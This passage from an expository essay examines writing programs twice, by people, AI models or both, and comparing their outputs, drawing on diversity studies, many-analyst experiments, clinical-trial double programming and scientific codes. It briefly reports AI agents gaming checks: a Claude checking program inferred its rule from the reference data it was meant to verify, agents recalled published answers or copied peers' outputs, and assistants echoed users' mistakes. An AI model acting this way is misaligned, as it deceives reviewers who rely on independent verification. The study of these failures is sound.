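Asking a model to rewrite an existing program is an easy way to get code that looks different. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that has a language model write variants of a C function in C or Go. The tool compiles and tests the variants, then keeps only those that a formal equivalence checker proves behave like the original on all inputs. It combines these into one program that runs them all and stops if their outputs differ.

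The researchers obtained 234 variants of 30 functions from real cryptography and multimedia software, all of which the checker proved equivalent. After compilation, 126 of them were still distinct. The variants protect against errors in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. In one example, a faulty compiler made a correct C function return −1 instead of −3. A variant written differently may not trigger the same compiler error, so comparing the two can reveal the error.

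Galápagos is dependable for this purpose because it accepts only variants proven equivalent to the reference function. It therefore can't catch mistakes in that function, since every accepted variant must reproduce them. Given the insurer's first program, the same approach would produce many different-looking programs that all leave out the 2020 payments, and it would reject a program that included them.

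## AI-written programs paired with human-written ones

If AI-written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because the models learned from much the same text, the insurer could ask a person to write the second version. That helps only if human-written programs tend to fail on different inputs. Ron and colleagues gave coding agents the same task as the 1986 students but didn't pair the agents' programs with the students'. Almeida and colleagues did pair AI-written programs with human-written ones, using far more programs and three other tasks.

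The tasks come from the contest website that van der Meulen had used. In 3n+1, a program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The program must report the length of the longest such sequence that starts from any number between i and j. In Factors and Factorials, it must count how often each prime number occurs in the factorisation of N!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N. In Factovisors, it must determine whether m divides n!.

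People had submitted about 112,000 programs for these tasks before language models came into routine use. Almeida and colleagues kept each author's first usable program in each language, counting a program as usable if it gave the right output on at least one test. This left 19,070. Fourteen models, five commercial and nine that anyone can download, wrote another 74,400 programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal, of which 40,500 were usable. There were 99 tests for Factors and Factorials and 5,000 for each of the other tasks.

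### What the one-out-of-two measure counts

A one-out-of-two pair fails on an input only if both programs fail on it. Almeida and colleagues report the gain

R = (average failure rate of one program) / (average failure rate of a pair).

If each program fails on a fraction p of inputs and failures are independent, both programs in a pair fail on p² of them, so R = 1/p. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, R would be 10,000.

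This measure overstates the pair's reliability for someone who needs an answer. It counts a success whenever either program is right, but if the insurer's two totals differ, nobody yet knows which to use. The measure suits error detection much better, because a comparison misses an error only if both programs are wrong. The pair's failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of undetected errors. The true rate may be lower for 3n+1 and for Factors and Factorials, where two wrong outputs can differ, but it would hardly be lower for Factovisors, where the answer is yes or no.

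### Human pairs, AI pairs and mixed pairs

The human and AI programs differed in reliability, so comparing them directly would mix up the effects of reliability and diversity. Almeida and colleagues therefore removed the worst programs from each pool until the average failure rate reached a chosen level, a method they took from Popov, Stankovic and Strigini's *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (2012). The table gives the gains at matched failure rates where Almeida and colleagues state them.

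| Task | Failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,344 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | – | 100,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 330 | 657 | – | 1,000,000 |

On the 3n+1 problem, two human-written programs both fail on about one input in 1.7 million, two AI-written programs on one in 33 million, and a mixed pair on one in 63 million. On Factors and Factorials, the human pairs appear to do better, and on Factovisors the ranking depends on the reliability level. All the gains in the table are smaller than they would be if the programs failed independently.

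Pairs required to contain one AI-written and one human-written program did best in almost every comparison. Drawing two programs at random from a combined pool gave a gain of only 561 on 3n+1, less than pairing AI programs alone gave, because many of the random pairs consisted of two human-written programs.

For some pools on 3n+1, mixed pairs did better than independence predicts. Their failures were negatively correlated, as Littlewood and Miller's covariance model allows, so an AI program was less likely than usual to fail where a human program failed. Pairs of AI programs can also beat independence. On 3n+1, at a failure rate of one in 20,000, AI programs in C++ paired with AI programs in Java had a gain of 44,378, more than twice what independence would give.

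### Which inputs people and models find hard

On 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs for 3n+1, human programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial models about 2.5% of the time. The tests pair each i from 1 to 100 with each j from 1 to 50, and i is larger than j in exactly 3,725 of these pairs. Many people evidently assumed that the smaller number would come first. The downloadable models also had trouble with 3,725 inputs, so they probably made the same assumption.

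Matching also matters because the human programs fail so much more often than the commercial models' programs. On the 3,725 inputs, two human programs picked at random both fail about 18% of the time (0.43 × 0.43). A human program and a commercial model's program both fail about 1.1% of the time, and two programs from commercial models both fail about 0.06% of the time. Before any filtering, the best partner for a commercial model's program on this task is therefore another commercial model's program.

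On Factovisors, the inputs hard for people and those hard for models were more scattered. Commercial models rarely failed on 4,128 of the 5,000 inputs, while human programs failed between 5% and 20% of the time on 3,926. This is better evidence that people and models err differently, since one common mistake can't explain the whole pattern.

On Factors and Factorials, commercial models' programs failed more than 20% of the time on 98 of the 99 tests. Almeida and colleagues suspect that many of the programs had the right numbers but not the exact layout the test required. Someone comparing two versions would normally put both outputs into the same form first, which would eliminate such failures. The apparent difference between people and models on this task may therefore have little to do with arithmetic.

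### A few programs behind the largest ratios

The gains at very low failure rates depend on only a few programs. For Factors and Factorials, 2,091 human programs never failed. Adding two programs that each fail one test brings the pool to 2,093 programs and its average failure rate to just under one in 100,000. The reported gain at that level is also 2,093. The AI pool contains 1,205 programs that never failed, and its reported gain is 1,206. The pattern is the same for C programs alone, where the pools contain 896 and 383 programs that never failed and the gains are 897 and 384.

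These figures are consistent with a calculation that allows a program to be paired with itself. In a pool of n programs, a random draw picks the same program twice with probability 1/n, and such a pair fails as often as the single program does, so the gain cannot exceed n. The human and AI gains on Factors and Factorials are exactly at that limit, which means no two different programs in either pool failed together. The human gain is higher only because more human programs were perfect, so it is not evidence that people's failures overlap less.

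The advantage of AI pairs on 3n+1 is better supported. Without self-pairs, the human gain at a failure rate of one in 10,000 would stay at about 170, and the AI gain would rise to between 4,100 and 4,700. But excluding self-pairs narrows the lead of mixed pairs, which can't contain the same program twice. The ratio of their gain to that of AI pairs on 3n+1 falls from 1.9 to about 1.4, and the ratio of their gain to that of human pairs on Factovisors at one in 100,000 falls from 1.9 to about 1.2.

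The largest ratio in the study is a gain of over 2.9 million for human programs paired with those of downloadable models on 3n+1, at a failure rate of one in 100,000. Almeida and colleagues call it deceptive. With roughly 8,000 human and 6,000 AI programs in the pools, it corresponds to about one pair of programs failing together on one test, and one more such failure would have halved it. On Factovisors at the same failure rate, the gain for human programs was only 167 when paired with downloadable models' programs, but 1,251 with commercial models' programs.

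A more practical difficulty is that filtering requires knowing the right outputs, so the insurer can't use it to discard unreliable versions. Almeida and colleagues also report gains for mixed pairs without the filter of about 2.3 on 3n+1, 8.2 on Factors and Factorials and 15.2 on Factovisors. They used models whose temperature they could adjust, but changing it made no difference to these gains. The unfiltered gains are a better guide to what an ordinary user would get from a second program of unknown quality, although a user would probably choose a better model.

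### Beyond three contest tasks

The tasks are short, and the models may have seen them before. Programs and discussions for such tasks have been online for years, so a commercial model may have learned from other people's mistakes that i can be larger than j. The tests for 3n+1 also used only small numbers, so they couldn't expose faults that appear only with large ones. Popov and colleagues studied forced diversity in a large population of human-written programs and found that the gains varied greatly between tasks and followed no simple rule. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule for mixed pairs.

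Other research suggests that AI-written and human-written programs will share some faults but not others. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on completing code where programmers had previously made mistakes, and 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. The share would be lower in ordinary code, since the test used only places where people had gone wrong, and the models are now old. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study that found the usual human mistakes in AI-written code and another that identified ten bug patterns unlike those in human code.

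A comparison using real survey data is closer to the insurer's kind of work. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each analyse 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. None of the agents' statistical models exactly matched a human one, but the estimates were broadly similar. The clearest exception was for a scale that combined several survey questions, where both agents' results differed from the human teams' in the same direction, apparently because the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions. Comparing only the two agents might have missed this shared difference, which the human analyses revealed. The difference isn't proof of an error, because the question has no agreed right answer.

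### When the human author has an AI assistant

Almeida and colleagues used human-written programs that predate AI assistants, and they left AI-assisted programming to future work. Today, a person asked to write the second version may well get help from a model, possibly the same one that wrote the first.

If a person writing the second program borrows even occasionally from the AI model that wrote the first, the two programs can fail together much more often. Suppose an AI program and an unaided person's program each fail on 1% of inputs, independently, so both fail on 0.01%. If the person takes the critical step from the same model a tenth of the time, including any mistakes, both fail on about 0.11% (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.01%), about eleven times as often.

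Some people borrow far more than that. In *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026), only 10 students (6.8%) handed in code that overlapped little or not at all with what the AI had given them. Experienced programmers may keep more control. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 long-lived projects before and after AI tools arrived. Similarity between functions fell in the Java projects and did not change significantly in the Python ones.

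Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to data-science contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike, especially variable names and the code that loads and rearranges data, but the general approach did not. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a random seed used the number 42, an old programmers' joke that AI assistants appear to have spread. Burtch's explanation for the overall pattern is that people still choose the method themselves and leave routine details to the assistant. The insurer's inner join is one such detail, so two people could choose different methods and still get the same faulty join from their assistants. However, neither study measured failures, and similar code need not fail on the same inputs.

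People also find it hard to correct an AI answer once they have seen it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed online participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model had been right, but by only 5.3 points where it had been wrong, an increase that could be due to chance. Even without this influence, people had limited room to correct the model. It was wrong on about 31% of the questions in the main test, but it was wrong while people were right in only 8.9% of cases. The participants weren't experts, who might have caught more errors.

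The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. Users can also influence assistants. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), assistants repeated some of the users' own mistakes in their advice, and users whose mistakes were repeated did worse in the end. If an author asks an assistant to confirm a doubtful step, its agreement may therefore be very weak evidence that the step is correct.

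Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, models a worker who treats an AI's recommendation as separate evidence although it partly rests on what the worker already knows. Because the worker counts the shared evidence twice, a more capable AI can make the final decision less accurate. The paper also reports that AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on one dataset, so assistance can still be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise make many mistakes. With that help, the person's version becomes more reliable, but it is weaker evidence of whether the AI's version is right.

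The most direct test, reported in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams to reproduce published social-science results and look for errors in the research code. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results and teams with ChatGPT 91%, but the teams without AI found significantly more major errors. An earlier account, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), lists the models as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. Also, the teams examined existing code instead of writing their own, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a program written by an AI-assisted person fails in the same cases as one written by an AI.

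To be cautious, the insurer can have the person write and save a complete version before consulting any assistant. If that takes too long, the person can at least decide alone how to match payments to rates and what to do about missing years, then use a different model from the one the first author used for the rest. The insurer should also record which parts the assistant wrote, because agreement on those parts is between two models.

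## Errors in the shared specification, and double programming in clinical trials

A person who writes the second version without a model's help still works from the same specification and files as the first author, so a mistake in either will affect both versions.

The insurer's specification might leave out the legal costs of disputed claims, although the managers who asked for the total count them as payouts. The payment file might list one large claim twice. Or the total might be correct but useless to the managers. If they want to know whether premiums are keeping up with claims, they need yearly figures next to the number of policies, not a single sum for ten years.

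Suppose 3% of specifications or data files contain an error like these. In the better of the two 90% pairs from earlier, only 0.12% of agreed answers break the specification. If versions agree as often on a bad specification as on a good one, about 3.1% of that pair's agreed answers are wrong for what the user needed (1 − 0.97 × 0.9988). The second version is still well worth having, because a single version would be wrong 12.7% of the time, but further versions could lower the error rate by only about another 0.1 percentage points.

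Catching the remaining errors requires information from outside the specification and the files. The insurer can compare the total with its audited accounts, unless the accountants used the same payment file. It can trace a few dozen payments back to the original claims. It can also calculate the result for a tiny example and ask the managers whether that is the number they meant.

### Ambiguity that divides authors and ambiguity that doesn't

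If two implementers read an ambiguous specification differently, their outputs will usually differ and somebody will investigate, as with the angle conditions in the specification that Ron and colleagues gave their agents. If both choose the same unintended reading, their outputs match and nobody notices the ambiguity.

If each author independently picks the unintended reading with probability f, all N authors pick it with probability f^N. When f = 0.5, this probability is 25% for two authors and about 3% for five. When f = 0.9, it is 81% for two and 59% for five. Adding versions is therefore a good remedy for wording that authors read in different ways, but a poor one for wording whose obvious meaning is not the intended one.

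Both cases occurred in an experiment in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), in which 150 Claude Code agents analysed ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One question was how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Both can be true because the fund's price rose, so fewer shares could change hands for more money. The choice of measure accounts for 95% of the variance between the agents' answers. Anyone who compared a few answers would probably have noticed it.

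All 150 agents also fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares, so comparing their results could not expose this choice. In the earlier study with human teams on which Gao and Xiao modelled theirs, 58% of the teams worked with relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instruction sheet helped steer the agents to a trend line without naming one, because it asked for an average change per year.

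Whether an ambiguity comes to light also depends on which models do the work. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Two Claude agents picked at random would disagree about counting shares 48% of the time, two Codex agents 6%, and one of each 59%. A user with only Codex agents would probably have seen agreement and assumed the question was settled. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running any AI data analysis with models from at least two providers. Its own evidence comes from a single task, but the volume question illustrates why the advice makes sense.

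### Writing the specification twice

If a single specification is the weak point, the insurer can have two people each write one from the managers' request, without seeing each other's text. Somebody then compares the two documents before any programming starts. If one writer subtracts refunds and the other doesn't mention them, the insurer has found a gap. Alternatively, each specification can go to a different programmer, so comparing the outputs tests the specifications as well as the programs.

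A coding agent can now write a second program in minutes, but a second specification takes another person who understands the business and what the number is for. Programming from two specifications also produces more disagreements, and each takes longer to trace because the cause may lie in either document or either program. Comparing the documents first avoids much of this work, though the comparison can miss a difference when the two writers use the same word for different things.

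The two writers are not fully independent either. Both start from the same request, so if the managers asked for the wrong number, both will specify it. Two people from the same department may also share an assumption so familiar that neither writes it down.

The list of assumptions described earlier is a substitute that takes less work, provided that each programmer writes it before any code and the insurer settles the open points for everyone. But the list contains only the gaps that a programmer notices, and a programmer who sees only one way to read a passage of the specification won't list it as a gap.

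No list is likely to be complete either. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an attempt to sort 1,120 choices from AI-run analyses into a fixed set of categories. About a third didn't fit, and in one case a choice outside the categories changed the conclusion.

### When correct versions disagree

A vague specification can also cause disagreements in which neither version is wrong. This is normal in research. For example, the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy doesn't determine which survey questions to use, which countries to include or which statistical model to fit. In a many-analyst study, organisers give the same data and hypothesis to many teams and compare the results.

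Alizadeh and colleagues compared their agents with human teams that had tested that hypothesis in an earlier study. The study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), reports that a little over half of the teams' estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions, of which 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data couldn't test it. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread in the original analysis, though Alizadeh and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that found a link with beliefs.

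AI analysts' results vary in much the same way. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used four models to run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, and an AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as unsound. The approved estimates for a question about television news and political views still ranged from negative to positive. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many variables to control for and whether to pool survey years.

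In some of the pilot runs, agents recalled the published answer to a well-known question instead of analysing the data. Two agents that did this would agree even though neither had computed anything.

Prompts shifted the conclusions too. The share of supportive conclusions was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the prompt openly encouraged a search for support than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference by itself. Other studies disagree about how much a stated belief matters. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposite beliefs often reported opposite conclusions from the same data, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues found that a stated belief hardly changed their agents' estimates or verdicts.

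When Claude Code was instructed to choose the results that best fit the hypothesis, its supportive verdicts rose from 2 of 20 runs to 18 of 20, while its estimates barely changed. Someone who compared only the estimates from two such runs would have missed the shift in verdicts. If the output includes a conclusion, the specification should therefore fix the rule for drawing it, such as how many estimates must be significant.

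### How far a tighter specification helps

The obvious response is to make the specification more detailed. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested this by having 146 teams do the same task three times. The teams estimated how much DACA, a US programme for immigrants who had arrived as children, raised their chance of working full-time. In the second round, the organisers specified which people to compare. In the third, they also supplied a cleaned dataset.

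| What the teams received | Middle half of estimates (percentage points) | Middle half of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Question and data source | 1.4 to 5.1 | 61,600 to 356,787 |
| Question, data source and research design | 1.5 to 5.8 | 18,981 to 48,125 |
| Research design and cleaned data | 3.1 to 5.8 | 17,379 to 17,382 |

The written design didn't bring the estimates closer together, partly because some teams didn't follow it. A team that followed it exactly should have had about 17,382 people in the second round, but at least three-quarters of the teams had more than that. Comparing row counts would have revealed most of these departures before anyone looked at an estimate.

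The cleaned data narrowed the middle of the range, but extreme estimates remained and the change in overall variance could be due to chance. Any mistake the organisers made in cleaning the data would also have reached every team.

Bertran and colleagues had more success with a detailed specification. They gave their agents the documented method of one human team that had studied whether football referees treat dark-skinned players more harshly. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result, and the choices the document left open didn't change the conclusion. They tested one method on one dataset, so other written methods may leave much more room for different results.

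Teams can fail to reproduce a published result even though the original authors have already made every choice. In Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), *The reliability of replications*, 85 teams tried to reproduce one study of immigration and social policy. Teams with the original code matched 76.9% of the study's results to within 1%, while teams with only a description matched 48.1%. Just 3 of the 46 teams with only a description matched nearly all the results.

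The researchers read each team's code to find out why. They counted 29 clear mistakes, such as copying a line and forgetting to change the variable name, and 62 cases in which a team had handled a detail in its usual way, which differed from the original study's. For example, the original study counted a person whose job was "helping a family member" as working part-time, while some teams counted that person as unemployed and others as outside the labour force. Another 22 cases could have been either a mistake or a habit. Differences in habit were therefore about twice as common as clear mistakes, so a person settling a disagreement shouldn't assume that somebody made a mistake.

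Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents the same published study. When given the original code, both agents reproduced its coefficients exactly. With only the description of the methods, they matched about 1% or fewer. A match required several figures per result to agree to three decimal places. On the looser test of whether an effect had the same direction and statistical significance, Claude Code matched 69% and Codex 78%.

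Much of the gap came from four data choices that the published paper and its supplement don't mention. One was how to treat the value 999,996 in an income column, where it meant "no answer". Such choices changed the number of respondents by up to about 1,000 per outcome. All four were in the original code, but a second author mustn't see that code, so such decisions belong in the specification.

### Disagreement that voting can't settle

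If the versions differ because of defensible choices, a majority vote only selects the most popular choice. In the trading experiment, a vote on how to measure volume would have picked dollars among the Claude agents and shares among the Codex agents.

Letting the agents discuss their results doesn't resolve much of the disagreement either. Gao and Xiao had their agents review one another's reports, after which 42% changed their measure but the overall spread of results stayed nearly the same. They then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Among agents that ended up with the same kind of measure, the spread shrank by 80% to 99%, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. In trial runs without isolation, some agents found and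 copied other agents' outputs.

Computing the answer under every defensible choice is more informative. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one AI agent lists the choices, a second decides which are valid before anyone sees a result, and a third runs the combinations. They applied it to ten published studies, at a median cost of $56 per study. The share of valid analyses that supported a study's main conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative definition.

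The percentages depend on which choices the agents propose and accept, so they are not probabilities that a conclusion is true. The insurer can use the results to see which choices affect the total most. If counting refunds changes the total by €30 million and the rounding rule changes it by €200, the managers only need to decide whether to count refunds.

### Double programming in clinical trials

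Many organisations that run clinical trials routinely compute results twice, a practice called double programming. A statistical analysis plan describes how to analyse the trial, and more detailed specifications define each variable, such as a patient's first day of treatment. A production programmer writes the programs that create the datasets and tables for the trial report. A second, quality-control programmer derives the same outputs from the same documents and data. The two compare their outputs and resolve any differences.

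Gupta (2025), in *Is Double Programming Really Required For Validation?*, writes that the two programmers' results usually differ because one of them forgot a condition or a detail of the specification. Gupta argues for abandoning double programming and advises a company with an AI-based alternative, but this account of everyday practice is plausible.

Regulators require quality control but do not require double programming. The international guideline for good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), makes the trial's sponsor responsible for "appropriate and documented quality control of statistical programming and data analysis" and requires the sponsor to keep data transformations traceable. Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2024) report in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* that the UK regulator's guide lists six acceptable approaches. These include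 double programming, reusing validated code, and combining code review with checks of the output against the raw data.

Gamble and colleagues also surveyed the UK's registered academic trials units in 2017. Of the 31 that replied, 24 used independent programming, mostly for the trial's primary outcome, and 10 used code review. Only 3 of the 24 used a formal risk assessment to decide where to apply independent programming. Drug companies and their contractors seem to apply it more widely. A working group of PHUSE, an association of clinical data professionals, found in an internal survey that both consistently use it for datasets in the industry's standard formats.

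In the working group's paper, *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, Finnemeyer and Phares (2026) name three weaknesses of double programming. It takes the time of two programmers. It can't easily detect a misunderstanding of the plan, the specifications or the source data, because both programmers rely on all three. The second programmer also usually has access to the first one's results, and occasionally to the code.

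At worst, the checker works backwards from those results. Suppose the specification asks for each patient's weight before treatment, and some patients have two such weights on file. The production programmer uses the earlier weight and the checker uses the later one. When the results don't match, the checker tries the earlier weight, gets a match and moves on. The record now shows agreement, although neither programmer asked which weight the specification meant.

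Finnemeyer and Phares recommend reserving full double programming for outputs where an error is both likely and serious, such as a complicated measure of whether the drug works. This would save a lot of effort on simple listings. But it wouldn't protect the most important outputs from a shared misreading, so somebody also needs to question the specification for those outputs.

### Claude as the second programmer

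By one estimate, quality control takes 30% to 50% of programming effort in clinical trials. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation*, cite this figure as a reason to have a language model write the checking code. Both work at the drug company Merck, but the paper gives their own views. In their design, one instance of Claude may write the production code, while another, with separate credentials, writes the checking code from only the specifications and the raw trial data.

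Before writing any code, the checking instance writes down the source, the rule, the unusual cases and anything the specification leaves unclear for each variable. Claude writes the code only after a human programmer has reviewed this plan and settled the open points. The ambiguities are therefore listed before the first comparison, when nobody can yet be tempted to resolve them by matching the other program.

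Yan and Zhang tested the method on public data from an Alzheimer's trial with 254 patients. Claude wrote Python programs for five datasets, and the researchers compared the outputs with validated reference datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Variables compared | Average match | Lowest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 254 | 27 | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| Side effects | 1,191 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Time to event | 254 | 6 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
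| Laboratory results | 37,132 | 5 | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Cognitive tests | 12,463 | 6 | 97.1% | 90.9% |

Of the 54 variables compared, 43 matched on every record. The averages understate the mismatches in the other 11. The visit number in the cognitive tests matched least often, differing in more than 1,100 records because Claude's program used a different rule to assign visits to time periods. The programs passed all 13 logical checks that Yan and Zhang had prepared, such as whether treatment starts before it ends, so those checks evidently couldn't detect the remaining mismatches.

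Before writing any code, Claude flagged 11 ambiguities, all of which Yan and Zhang consider real gaps in the specifications. One was whether a patient counts as treated if the treatment record has no date. The list was useful but incomplete. The paper concludes that every remaining mismatch traces to an ambiguity flagged in advance, but Claude flagged none for the laboratory dataset, where one variable matched on only 96.2% of records because of a difference in coding conventions.

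Claude's program for the patient dataset broke the separation that the method depends on. The specification required small trial sites to be combined into a group but did not define "small", and the program inferred the rule from the reference data it was meant to check. An automated code review caught this. Yan and Zhang point out that access controls would block it in real use, but the test evidently ran without them. A match on the site grouping is therefore not evidence that the grouping is correct. The incident also shows that an agent may fill a gap in the specification by looking up the answer if it has access to it, much as a human checker may work backwards from the first result.

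The process took about 84 minutes, including 46 of human review, plus 10 to 15 minutes for difficult variables. People familiar with the data estimated that the same job would take three to five working days by hand. Even if that estimate is too high, the process saves a lot of time. But the trial's specifications were unusually clear, and both the data and the reference datasets are public, so Claude may have been trained on them.

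The test also doesn't measure how often two instances of Claude make the same mistake, which is the main question about double programming with AI. Yan and Zhang scored one set of Claude's programs against known answers, which measures how often Claude is wrong, but they didn't have a second instance write production code. If both instances assigned visits by the same wrong rule, their outputs would match and the comparison would flag none of those 1,100 or so records. Yan and Zhang warn that instances of one model will tend to misread a specification in the same way, and they rely on the human reviewer to notice. Researchers could use the reference data to measure shared errors directly, by having several instances and several models each write the programs and counting the records on which two of them return the same wrong value.

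## Reimplementation in scientific and mathematical computing

Trial sponsors deliberately pay for a second program, but in science and mathematics one often exists already because rival groups wrote their own. Researchers can compare the programs' outputs even when nobody knows the right answer.

### Nine packages for the same seismic data

Oil exploration companies record echoes from underground rock and process them with very large programs. They kept these programs secret from competitors, so each company wrote its own code for the same published algorithms. Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, took advantage of this by comparing nine packages, each about 750,000 lines long, on the same marine survey. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every adjustable setting, and the researchers compared the data at 14 points along the way. Hatton (1997),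 in *The T-Experiments*, describes the experiment in detail.

Some packages had shifted the data by one or two time samples, a sign of off-by-one errors in the code. The researchers removed these shifts before measuring the differences between packages, which would otherwise have looked even larger.

| Comparison point | Approximate spread between packages |
|---|---|
| 1–2, reading the data from tape | 0.001% |
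| 4 | 8% |
| 6–10, heavy computation | 30–100% |
| After data compression | 20% |
| 14, where geologists inspect the result | 100% |

The packages' results agreed to six significant figures at the start and to only one by the end. Hatton warns that such differences could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

In an earlier test, a single package run on different machines had given results that agreed to four figures, so the computers did not cause the disagreement. No single package caused it either, because the package furthest from the others changed from point to point. Vague specifications increased the disagreement, which was two to seven times larger on 20 further steps where companies used their own variants of an algorithm.

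The researchers reported several discrepancies to the package's developers, without taking a vote on which result was correct. Each time, the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. This is very good evidence that faults caused those discrepancies, but nobody traced most of the others to a cause.

### Materials codes that came to agree

Researchers use density functional theory to calculate the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. The theory requires an approximation for part of the interaction between electrons. Once researchers choose one, the equations are fixed and every program should give the same answer. But published values for the size of silicon's repeating crystal unit, all based on the same approximation, once differed by 0.05 ångström, about as much as they differed from experiment.

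In 2016, Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, in *Reproducibility in density-functional theory calculations of solids*, compared 15 codes in 40 variants on crystals of 71 chemical elements. The group consisted of 69 developers and expert users. For each crystal, every code calculated how the energy E depends on the volume V. The difference between codes a and b is then

Δ = √( ∫ (E_b(V) − E_a(V))² dV / (0.12 V₀) ),

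where V₀ is the crystal's resting volume and the integral runs from 0.94V₀ to 1.06V₀. This is the typical gap between the two energy curves, after the researchers have lined up their lowest points. Averaging it over the 71 crystals gives one number per pair of codes.

The most precise codes differed from one another by at most 1 meV (a thousandth of an electronvolt) per atom. Careful laboratory measurements for copper, silver and gold differed by about as much. Most recent versions of the faster codes, which simplify the treatment of electrons near the nucleus, came within about 1 meV of the precise ones, while several older versions did much worse. The spread for silicon had shrunk to 0.01 ångström.

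To find the source of the remaining differences, the researchers gave four similar codes the same settings for osmium. Three then agreed to within 0.04 meV. The fourth still differed by about 0.2 meV, partly because it treats relativistic effects differently, which is a choice of method rather than a fault.

All the codes used the same approximation for the electrons, so their agreement can't show that the approximation is good. Developers had also begun using Δ to improve some of the newer variants, so those variants' good scores are weaker evidence about properties that Δ doesn't cover, such as magnetism, than they would otherwise be.

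### Three searches for a projective plane

A projective plane of order ten would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on every line, in which any two lines meet at exactly one point. Lam's problem is whether one exists. Lam, Thiel and Swiercz searched by computer in 1989 and found none, and Roy confirmed this with a separate search in 2011. Both searches used specially written programs, and readers had to trust that they hadn't skipped anything.

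Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, instead translated the hardest part of the problem into logical formulas for SAT solvers. These general-purpose programs look for a way to make a formula true. When a solver finds none, it can write out a proof that none exists, which a separate program checks.

The new search also found no plane. Like the earlier ones, it worked in stages, filling in a table of which points lie on which lines, one block at a time. The 1989 search and the new one both found 66 ways to fill the first block, but in the 45 cases that needed a further search, eight of their counts for the second block differed.

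| Case | Count in 1989 | New count |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7,397 | 7,059 |
| 12 | 10,966 | 10,635 |
| 16 | 5,958 | 8,040 |
| 23 | 8,033 | 7,971 |
| 39 | 1,010 | 505 |
| 56 | 1,554 | 794 |
| 58 | 4,329 | 4,188 |
| 66 | 662 | 168 |

Counting too many possibilities only wastes time. The 1989 programs may have listed some equivalent arrangements more than once, and their count for case 39 is exactly double the new one. The discrepancy in case 16 is more serious because, if the new count is right, the original search missed at least 2,082 possibilities, any of which might have led to a plane.

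The overall totals, 639,624 and 639,075, differ by less than 0.1% because the errors partly cancel. Roy's total matches neither. All three searches reached the same final answers, so comparing only those would not have revealed the discrepancies.

The new counts are preferable because their proofs have been checked. Bright and colleagues also solved the formulas again without their shortcut for removing equivalent arrangements. This took about 150 times as long and confirmed that they had missed nothing in the second block. They couldn't find out what went wrong in the earlier searches because the code and data no longer exist. Their result still depends on some unverified scripts and on older theorems that no computer has checked.

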